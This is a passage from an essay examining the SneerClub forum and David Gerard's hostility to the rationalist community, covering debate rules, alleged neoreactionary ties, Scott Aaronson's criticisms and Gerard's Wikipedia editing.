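It works less well as a reason to refuse debate. Scientology's critics had good reason not to expect a fair hearing. The Church demanded that the people running the server for Gerard's site reveal who had made it. LessWrong, by contrast, let him post thousands of comments, and its users upvoted his criticism when he put it well. Effective altruists also tried to engage with him, though they may have misjudged what sort of website RationalWiki was. After he created its article about them in 2014, two of them, including the writer Kelsey Piper, tried to improve it. Gerard reverted one of the attempts and another user reverted the other.

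A bigger problem is that the toilet-cleaning metaphor assumes a group's ideas are worthless, which its members would dispute. A critic therefore needs evidence of harm before sneering instead of debating. Gerard had such evidence about Scientology, but his main evidence about the rationalists was political.

### The rule against debate

The sidebar of the community on awful.systems reads, "This is sneer club, not debate club. Unless it's amusing debate." Members must especially avoid debating "race scientists", people who claim that science shows some races are innately less intelligent than others. Moderators ban race scientists and delete their posts.

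The main rule is partly meant to keep the place fun, as the exception suggests, and members break it fairly often. In July 2025 a visitor defended the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that any being able to suffer deserves moral consideration. A regular argued in several comments about whether yeast can suffer, then told the visitor to bring better arguments to "Debate Club", and someone else pointed out that this was not debate club.

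Moderators could also use the rule to end an argument. A member who enjoyed the sneering but took AI risk very seriously started the thread *Are they all wrong/ disingenuous?*, which grew into a long dispute. A moderator whom the archive doesn't name locked it as "a worked example of why sneerclub is not debate club". One participant reported being banned for disagreeing and called the forum an echo chamber. Others had disagreed at length in the same thread, so disagreement alone may not have been the reason.

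The serious argument for the rule is that debate helps bad ideas by giving them a hearing. It also favours whoever has the most free time, and onlookers may think that the last person still talking has won. If so, a community that wants to keep an idea out should refuse to debate it. Gerard does not seem to have made this argument explicitly, although he complained that Alexander was too patient with neoreactionaries. He also commented on Eruditorum Press (2016) that "life is too short to read Moldbug", using Curtis Yarvin's pen name.

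Better evidence comes from an anonymous commenter on Aaronson's *De-sneering my life*, a February 2019 post about giving up reading SneerClub. The commenter had spent more than two years in the Culture War thread, a discussion of race, gender, immigration and similar subjects on the Slate Star Codex subreddit that drew thousands of comments a week. Alexander had just had the moderators move the thread to The Motte. The commenter had argued, mostly calmly but with some mockery, against white nationalists whose posts other users upvoted heavily. "We lost that debate", the commenter wrote, because the racists outnumbered their opponents and had infinite time. Other liberals left, leaving those who stayed even more outnumbered, and eventually the commenter gave up too and started reading SneerClub for relief.

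A second commenter similarly said that the same people brought the same studies every week, and that calling them white nationalists could get a user banned. This commenter hated SneerClub's sneering but was glad to find a place where people would use that term. In *Where did this sub come from?*, one member said that SneerClub was attracting more and more former Slate Star Codex fans.

Aaronson replied that he had spent some hours in the thread and found appalling comments, but that as often as not someone had calmly replied with a counterargument. He thought places like that were rare and worth preserving. He added that decent people had sneered at Hitler in the 1930s and at Donald Trump more recently, and neither man had gone away, so perhaps it was time to try open argument.

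The historical examples don't prove much, because plenty of people also argued with both men, and that didn't stop them either. The commenter's two years are better evidence about the thread than Aaronson's few hours, and Aaronson later wrote that he too would have "zero interest in confronting the same people week after week". But he fairly questioned whether unhappy readers had sought out the worst material and scrolled past the rest. One reader cited a survey in which most of the forum leaned left. The commenter replied that a survey of users doesn't show who talks most, and that on the blog itself right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among the frequent commenters.

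The testimony supports only the conclusion that calm argument can fail where opponents have the numbers, the time and the votes, and that it is reasonable to leave such a place or to ban white nationalists from one's own. It doesn't show that ridicule works any better, and the commenter was open to the idea that sneering at the alt-right was useless or even counterproductive. A lesson about people who want an ethnostate also doesn't apply to someone asking a sincere question about AI, who was the one outnumbered on SneerClub.

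### Neoreaction

Gerard's political argument is the one he worked on hardest. He thought that rationalist spaces gave racists and neoreactionaries a polite hearing, and that politeness made them respectable. On this view, a critic who debates rationalists on their own terms is accepting the very manners that let the far right in. In 2025 Gerard was still listing the groups together, describing people around the social network Bluesky as "increasingly mask-off rationalists, coiners, neoreactionaries and transphobes". ("Coiners" are cryptocurrency enthusiasts.)

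Gerard said he had spent six months on research, editing and publicity for Elizabeth Sandifer's *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a book of essays whose title piece discusses Yudkowsky, Yarvin and the philosopher Nick Land together. Eruditorum Press described him as the volunteer copyeditor, to whom Sandifer sent the book in 2,000-word instalments, and Sandifer thanked him for pointing out sources. On Wikipedia, he later cited an essay about the book to support the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. The essay, the book and his own RationalWiki articles are therefore not independent evidence, although a reader could easily assume they are.

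Some connections between rationalists and neoreactionaries were real. Yarvin occasionally commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong split off from. Michael Anissimov worked for years at Yudkowsky's AI institute and became a prominent neoreactionary. But Anissimov told TracingWoodgrains that he had hidden his politics from his colleagues, and he only went public after the institute let him go in 2012. Yudkowsky wanted people to block neoreactionaries and delete their comments, and Alexander aimed his long rebuttal at Anissimov's claims. In his only post about LessWrong, Yarvin called it "Less Wrongthink". Fewer than 2% of LessWrong's users identified as neoreactionaries in the survey that Gerard himself added to the site's Wikipedia article. He then questioned the survey's reliability and eventually removed it.

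These facts refute the claim that rationalism was a neoreactionary movement, but they do less against the claim that it was too hospitable, because a survey of what people call themselves doesn't measure what they tolerate. Forum members can upvote neoreactionary posts even if only 2% of them are neoreactionaries. The survey also covered LessWrong, while the two commenters on Aaronson's blog were describing the Slate Star Codex subreddit. Alexander did move the Culture War thread, but another commenter on Aaronson's blog complained that he then advertised its new home as a "final middle-finger" to the people who had pressured him into moving it.

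An effective altruist replying to TracingWoodgrains thought the article understated the ties between rationalists and neoreactionaries. Even if the two groups had once been clearly separate, the commenter wrote, they no longer seemed to be, and the contact had moved offline to events such as Manifest (a forecasting conference) and an afterparty of Yarvin's. Going to a party is weak evidence of agreement, but it is fair evidence that the groups socialize, which is what Gerard was complaining about. It gives critics a reason to ask who rationalists invite and why, but has no bearing on whether rationalists are right about AI.

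## What do critics object to, and how have the sneerers answered?

Scott Aaronson, one of SneerClub's regular targets, wrote two long posts criticizing it. The first, from November 2017, is mostly about how the sneering worked. The second, from February 2019, is about how reading SneerClub affected him. Some of the best replies are in the comments under those posts.

### Quotations out of context

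Aaronson thought that SneerClub members would typically take a sentence out of context and reinterpret it until the writer looked like a right-wing villain. In one of his examples, Yudkowsky had written a story in which a character remarks that another seems to have no reason to be in the story, and sneerers supposedly took this to mean that Yudkowsky thought people unlike himself had no reason to exist. In the other, rationalists argued with neoreactionaries to rebut them, and sneerers treated the contact as a sign of secret sympathy.

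Aaronson's paraphrases of both cases clearly include some comic exaggeration, so they don't show how bad the original posts were. Gerard's complaint that rationalists were too welcoming to the far right is a more reasonable version of the second. The 2024 post about Nick Bostrom's interview is better evidence for Aaronson, because the poster quoted Bostrom's hedges and then joked as if he hadn't made them. But that post also illustrates the forum's main defence. Members usually linked or pasted what they were mocking, so anyone who doubted a sneer could check it.

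Checking that a quotation is accurate doesn't show whether it is typical. A commenter on Aaronson's second post pointed out that anybody can make a large and varied group look bad by collecting its members' worst remarks. The former Culture War participant who had turned to SneerClub for relief answered this objection by pointing to the audience's reaction, since a bad comment on its own is evidence only about its author. That commenter linked to some alarming comments, admitted to having cherry-picked them, and asked readers to notice how many upvotes they had and how few people had argued back.

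The same commenter explained why a random sample wouldn't settle the matter. Most comments in the subreddit were about nothing in particular, so one would look harmless even if most of the people who discussed race there were racists. The right sample would contain only comments about race. This is correct, but the commenter didn't have such a sample. Upvotes on hand-picked comments are some evidence, but they can't show how common such comments were.

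### Contempt that nothing could change

Aaronson also thought that once somebody was on the forum's list of enemies, members would sneer at anything that person said. He imagined a target saying it was a nice day and a member answering, "holy crap how much of an entitled nerdbro do you have to be". The imagined member objected that the day isn't nice for marginalised people, some of whom can't go outside.

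Aaronson compared r/SneerClub to RoastMe, a subreddit where people post photographs of themselves and ask strangers to insult them, which hundreds do, often mercilessly. Unlike r/SneerClub's targets, these people volunteer. After reading enough of the insults, Aaronson realised that the users could do this to anyone, however attractive or interesting, and that the insults lost much of their power as a result. The reasoning is sound, because if a group would mock someone whatever they did, its mockery is no evidence that they did anything wrong. Aaronson found this liberating, since it meant there was no point in trying to appease people who hated him.

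This description of the forum is exaggerated. Aaronson made up the example of the nice day, and members did sometimes give their targets credit. The member who parodied Slate Star Codex said that its reasoning was usually sound, and the one who criticised Bostrom over mass surveillance softened the charge when questioned. Both were writing in threads that newcomers had started, though, which may have made them more patient.

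Eli Schiff, a commenter who had written an essay defending critics, gave the best reply. He argued that harsh criticism is central to the pursuit of knowledge, and that it "needn't be constructive, nor useful to the person being criticized". He thought sneering has its place for the same reason mockery has a place in satire. He added that Aaronson's post was itself a sneer at critics who didn't meet his standard of decorum.

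Schiff, who was not a member, had never heard of SneerClub before reading the post. He mostly disagreed with its framing and didn't find it funny. Aaronson hadn't laughed either, which disappointed him because he would have enjoyed good zingers about people he knew, including himself. Their reactions count only slightly against the forum as satire, because many of its jokes were meant for insiders.

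Schiff's argument is a good defence of allowing such a forum to exist, but not of any particular sneer, since satire can be unfair or wrong. Aaronson replied that he was happy with harsh criticism of ideas, especially when the critic used it to build something better, but that sneering was almost by definition the opposite.

### Lack of substance

Aaronson had expected somebody on SneerClub to occasionally set personalities aside and discuss AI. He imagined a member granting that Yudkowsky, Elon Musk and Bostrom were all talking nonsense, then asking whether minds vastly smarter than ours are possible, what principle rules them out if they aren't, and what such a mind would want. "That never happens", he wrote. The full archive does contain exceptions, including the chemist's answer about drug discovery and the long exchange about existential risk, but both date from 2022 or later, so he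 may have been right about the forum he saw in 2017.

Aaronson also compared SneerClub to "Stop Timothy Gowers! !!!", a blog attacking a celebrated mathematician for preferring concrete problems to grand theories. Gowers filled his own blog with mathematics and explained it step by step, mistakes included, while his critic was angry about the state of the subject but explained hardly any of it. Aaronson saw the same contrast between Slate Star Codex, where he nearly always learned something even when he disagreed, and SneerClub, where the posts soon became predictable. Another commenter said that when two groups of employees accuse each other of being useless, a manager should find out which has done more verifiable work and get rid of the other.

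That may be a sensible way to run a company, but it doesn't show who is right. An auditor can find fraud at a company without making anything it sells. Schiff called Aaronson's mistake the "armchair fallacy", the idea that critics are not the equals of the people they criticise.

The comparison with Gowers's critic had another weakness, which a commenter pointed out. The critic had been trying to stay anonymous, and writing about his own research would have made that harder. He had also practically stopped blogging, which Aaronson admitted he hadn't noticed. Anonymity matters for SneerClub too. A pseudonymous chemist or computer scientist can't easily point to their published work, so outsiders will tend to underestimate what the members know.

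Aaronson also suggested that serious outside critics are hard to find because the thoughtful people in a field want to talk to anyone who criticises it thoughtfully, and the critic soon becomes a member of the field with some unorthodox opinions. He said this had more or less happened to him with the rationalists. If he is right, a forum of outsiders will keep losing its most constructive critics to the field they criticise. Gerard is an exception, since he spent years in friendly argument on LessWrong and became more hostile.

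### Bullying

By early 2019 Aaronson had been reading SneerClub for hours every week and lying awake wondering why two thousand Redditors hated him so much. He then stopped completely. In the comments he compared the habit to heroin and self-harm. He thought childhood bullying had left part of him convinced that society hated people like him, and still looking for proof. A commenter said this was called "masochistic epistemology", meaning the assumption that whatever hurts is true.

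SneerClub members made fun of Aaronson's fear that most people secretly despised him. He compared them to somebody who lectures you about your exaggerated fear of muggers while mugging you. This is a good answer to the charge of paranoia because the members did despise him, although he came to accept that most people did not.

SneerClub's members answered that Aaronson should stop reading the forum, and he said they had begged him to. The advice was good, and he called the result a "pure, unmitigated improvement" to his life. A forum that talks about people behind their backs is also easier to defend than one that follows them around. But this answer makes the target responsible for avoiding the forum, which is hard when people they know keep bringing it up. Aaronson first learned of SneerClub because Alexander linked to it.

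One commenter objected that Aaronson accused the forum of bad faith without giving evidence, and told him to engage with its opinions instead of saying how much he pitied its members. Aaronson had written that they came across as "angry, depressed, pathetic", and that reading the moderators' posts elsewhere on Reddit had cured him of his fear. Pitying them may have helped him quit, but it doesn't address anyone's criticisms.

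Another reader, who admired Aaronson's work, had joined SneerClub because its criticisms of Slate Star Codex and the Culture War thread seemed "fundamentally right". Aaronson had argued that nobody accuses YouTube's executives of secretly agreeing with the racist comments they fail to delete. The reader replied that a platform differs from a community. This seems right, because people who use YouTube may have nothing else in common, while people who gather around one writer's blog have to some extent chosen each other's company.

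The LessWrong thread about the "worldview gap" was a later attempt to get the two sides talking. Its author asked for answers that were free of jargon and "cringe-inducingly earnest". One commenter suggested telling the sneerers that conventional wisdom had been embarrassingly wrong in every previous era, so it would be quite a coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. Another thought that some members enjoyed being bullies while others had simply believed the bullies' stories about rationalists, and recommended talking to the second group directly and sincerely. A third doubted there was any gap to bridge, since SneerClub understood the rationalists' worldview well enough and just rejected it.

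Other LessWrong users were as contemptuous as those on SneerClub. One wrote that you might as well ask chimpanzees why they were throwing excrement at you. Another called this unfair to the chimpanzees, who might learn sign language and answer coherently. A participant, apparently the thread's author, said that comparing the other side to chimpanzees wasn't the best way to show how LessWrong was different. The SneerClub moderator who defended the sidebar as sarcasm was no more polite.

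One user predicted that no sneerer would post an interesting critique on LessWrong, and promised to reconsider if one did. SneerClub readers had already done something similar in 2019 on Aaronson's blog, where they argued politely and at length, and he replied in the same way. They came as admirers of Aaronson or Alexander, which probably made the exchange easier for both sides.

### Earning the right to mock

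Yudkowsky told Gerard that the right to mock an idea had to be earned by refuting it first. They were discussing RationalWiki's article on cold fusion, the claim that nuclear reactions can happen at fairly low temperatures instead of millions of degrees. Yudkowsky didn't believe in cold fusion either, but he objected to the introduction saying almost immediately that people now mainly used the idea as a scam.

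He thought the order of the arguments mattered a great deal. The article should start with the failure to reproduce the results, because strong, repeated experimental evidence would outweigh any theoretical objection. The lack of a good theory should come next, then the opinion of mainstream scientists, and only then the scams. He considered scams very weak evidence that an idea is false, since some scams use the word "quantum" and quantum physics is still true. He did want some mockery at the end, to warn readers that their friends would think them stupid for believing in cold fusion, but he thought a writer who began with mockery was bullying the reader into agreement. A RationalWiki editor removed the sentence about scams and thanked him.

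Some people in the discussion defended putting jokes first, because many readers will close an article that has no humour at the top. Somebody replied that readers also leave when they suspect the writer is mocking them, and that this will happen in every case that matters, when a reader is seriously considering the belief. The response was that committed believers rarely change their minds anyway, so the article might do better to aim at people who were merely credulous. Neither side had evidence about how readers behave.

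SneerClub doesn't meet Yudkowsky's standard, because most of its posts start with mockery and many never get to a refutation. But he was talking about an article meant to inform strangers. SneerClub's members were mostly talking to each other, and friends who all know why an idea is wrong don't need to give the reasons before every joke.

This defence works only if somebody has already refuted the idea being mocked. Scientists had refuted cold fusion, but the members who laughed at the idea of runaway AI self-improvement had no settled body of work to rely on. By Yudkowsky's standard, they could fairly mock some of the rationalists' invented probabilities, but not the general worry about powerful AI.

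### The New York Times and Wikipedia

TracingWoodgrains objected to Gerard mainly because readers of a newspaper or an encyclopedia would not know when a hostile critic had helped shape what they read. SneerClub's readers, by contrast, know they are reading mockery.

In June 2020, Alexander announced that Cade Metz of the *New York Times* was writing an article about his blog and planned to print his real name. Alexander asked him not to, citing his patients and the death threats he had received. According to TracingWoodgrains, Gerard started working on Alexander's Wikipedia article the next day and quickly became its most active editor. He repeatedly restored a reference to an obscure academic paper that Alexander had published under his real name.

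Alexander had already revealed his real name himself when the *Times* article came out in February 2021. After it appeared, Gerard wrote, "i sent Metz SO MUCH material for that NYT SlateStarCodex article". He said that multiple sources backed up every phrase and that he had encouraged Metz to use the name.

Gerard's conflict of interest came from sending a reporter material about a man whose Wikipedia article he was also editing. Sending well-sourced material would have been fine on its own. Under Wikipedia's policy, people should not edit the biography of an avowed rival or of someone with whom they are in a significant dispute. Gerard responded by demanding evidence from his Wikipedia edits. One of his defenders thought a conflict of interest had to be two-sided, and another argued that sanctions should prevent harm, not punish people. The second argument had some force, but a ban from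 one subject is a fairly mild way to prevent harm, and the editors voted for it.

Gerard had told TracingWoodgrains to "cobble together something from the extant public records". Those records support the article on at least one other sanction. Wikipedia's public list of editing restrictions included an indefinite ban on Gerard using his administrator's powers on pages relating to transgender people or issues. The ban followed a 2013 dispute, unrelated to rationalists, in which he locked the article on Chelsea Manning after another editor had changed its title to her new name.

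TracingWoodgrains also accused Gerard of judging sources by whether he agreed with them. On RationalWiki, Gerard had written of the *Huffington Post* that "the truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he called it perfectly normal for a news organisation. Years earlier, he had written most of an essay warning that editors could use the rules on reliable sources as a bludgeon. When LessWrong users discussed the article, one blamed Wikipedia's basic model, which is to repeat the majority view of academics and journalists even when they are wrong. Somebody replied that this didn't excuse editors who manipulated the list of acceptable sources. Both points seem fair, and the first explains why Gerard's edits were so hard to challenge one at a time.

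The edits probably had some effect, though the evidence here covers only two people. One LessWrong user recalled finding the site, liking a couple of articles, and then reading on Wikipedia about Roko's basilisk, which seemed to be an odd fixation of the community. The user stayed, but a friend later dismissed everyone on LessWrong as idiots because of the basilisk, apparently after reading the same page.

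Even readers who disliked Gerard criticised the way TracingWoodgrains told the story. One was uncomfortable with the psychological explanations and had to work to separate them from the documented facts. Another had found Gerard baffling on Tumblr years before and hoped the article would explain him, but still didn't understand him after reading it, because the explanations didn't seem to follow from the evidence around them. A third disliked seeing LessWrong applaud a story about good insiders and a bad outsider. TracingWoodgrains replied that the article labelled its opinions as opinions and that few people would have read a plain list of Wikipedia edits, but accepted the second reader's criticism.

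Gerard resigned as a Wikipedia administrator in July 2025, after somebody opened a recall petition against him.
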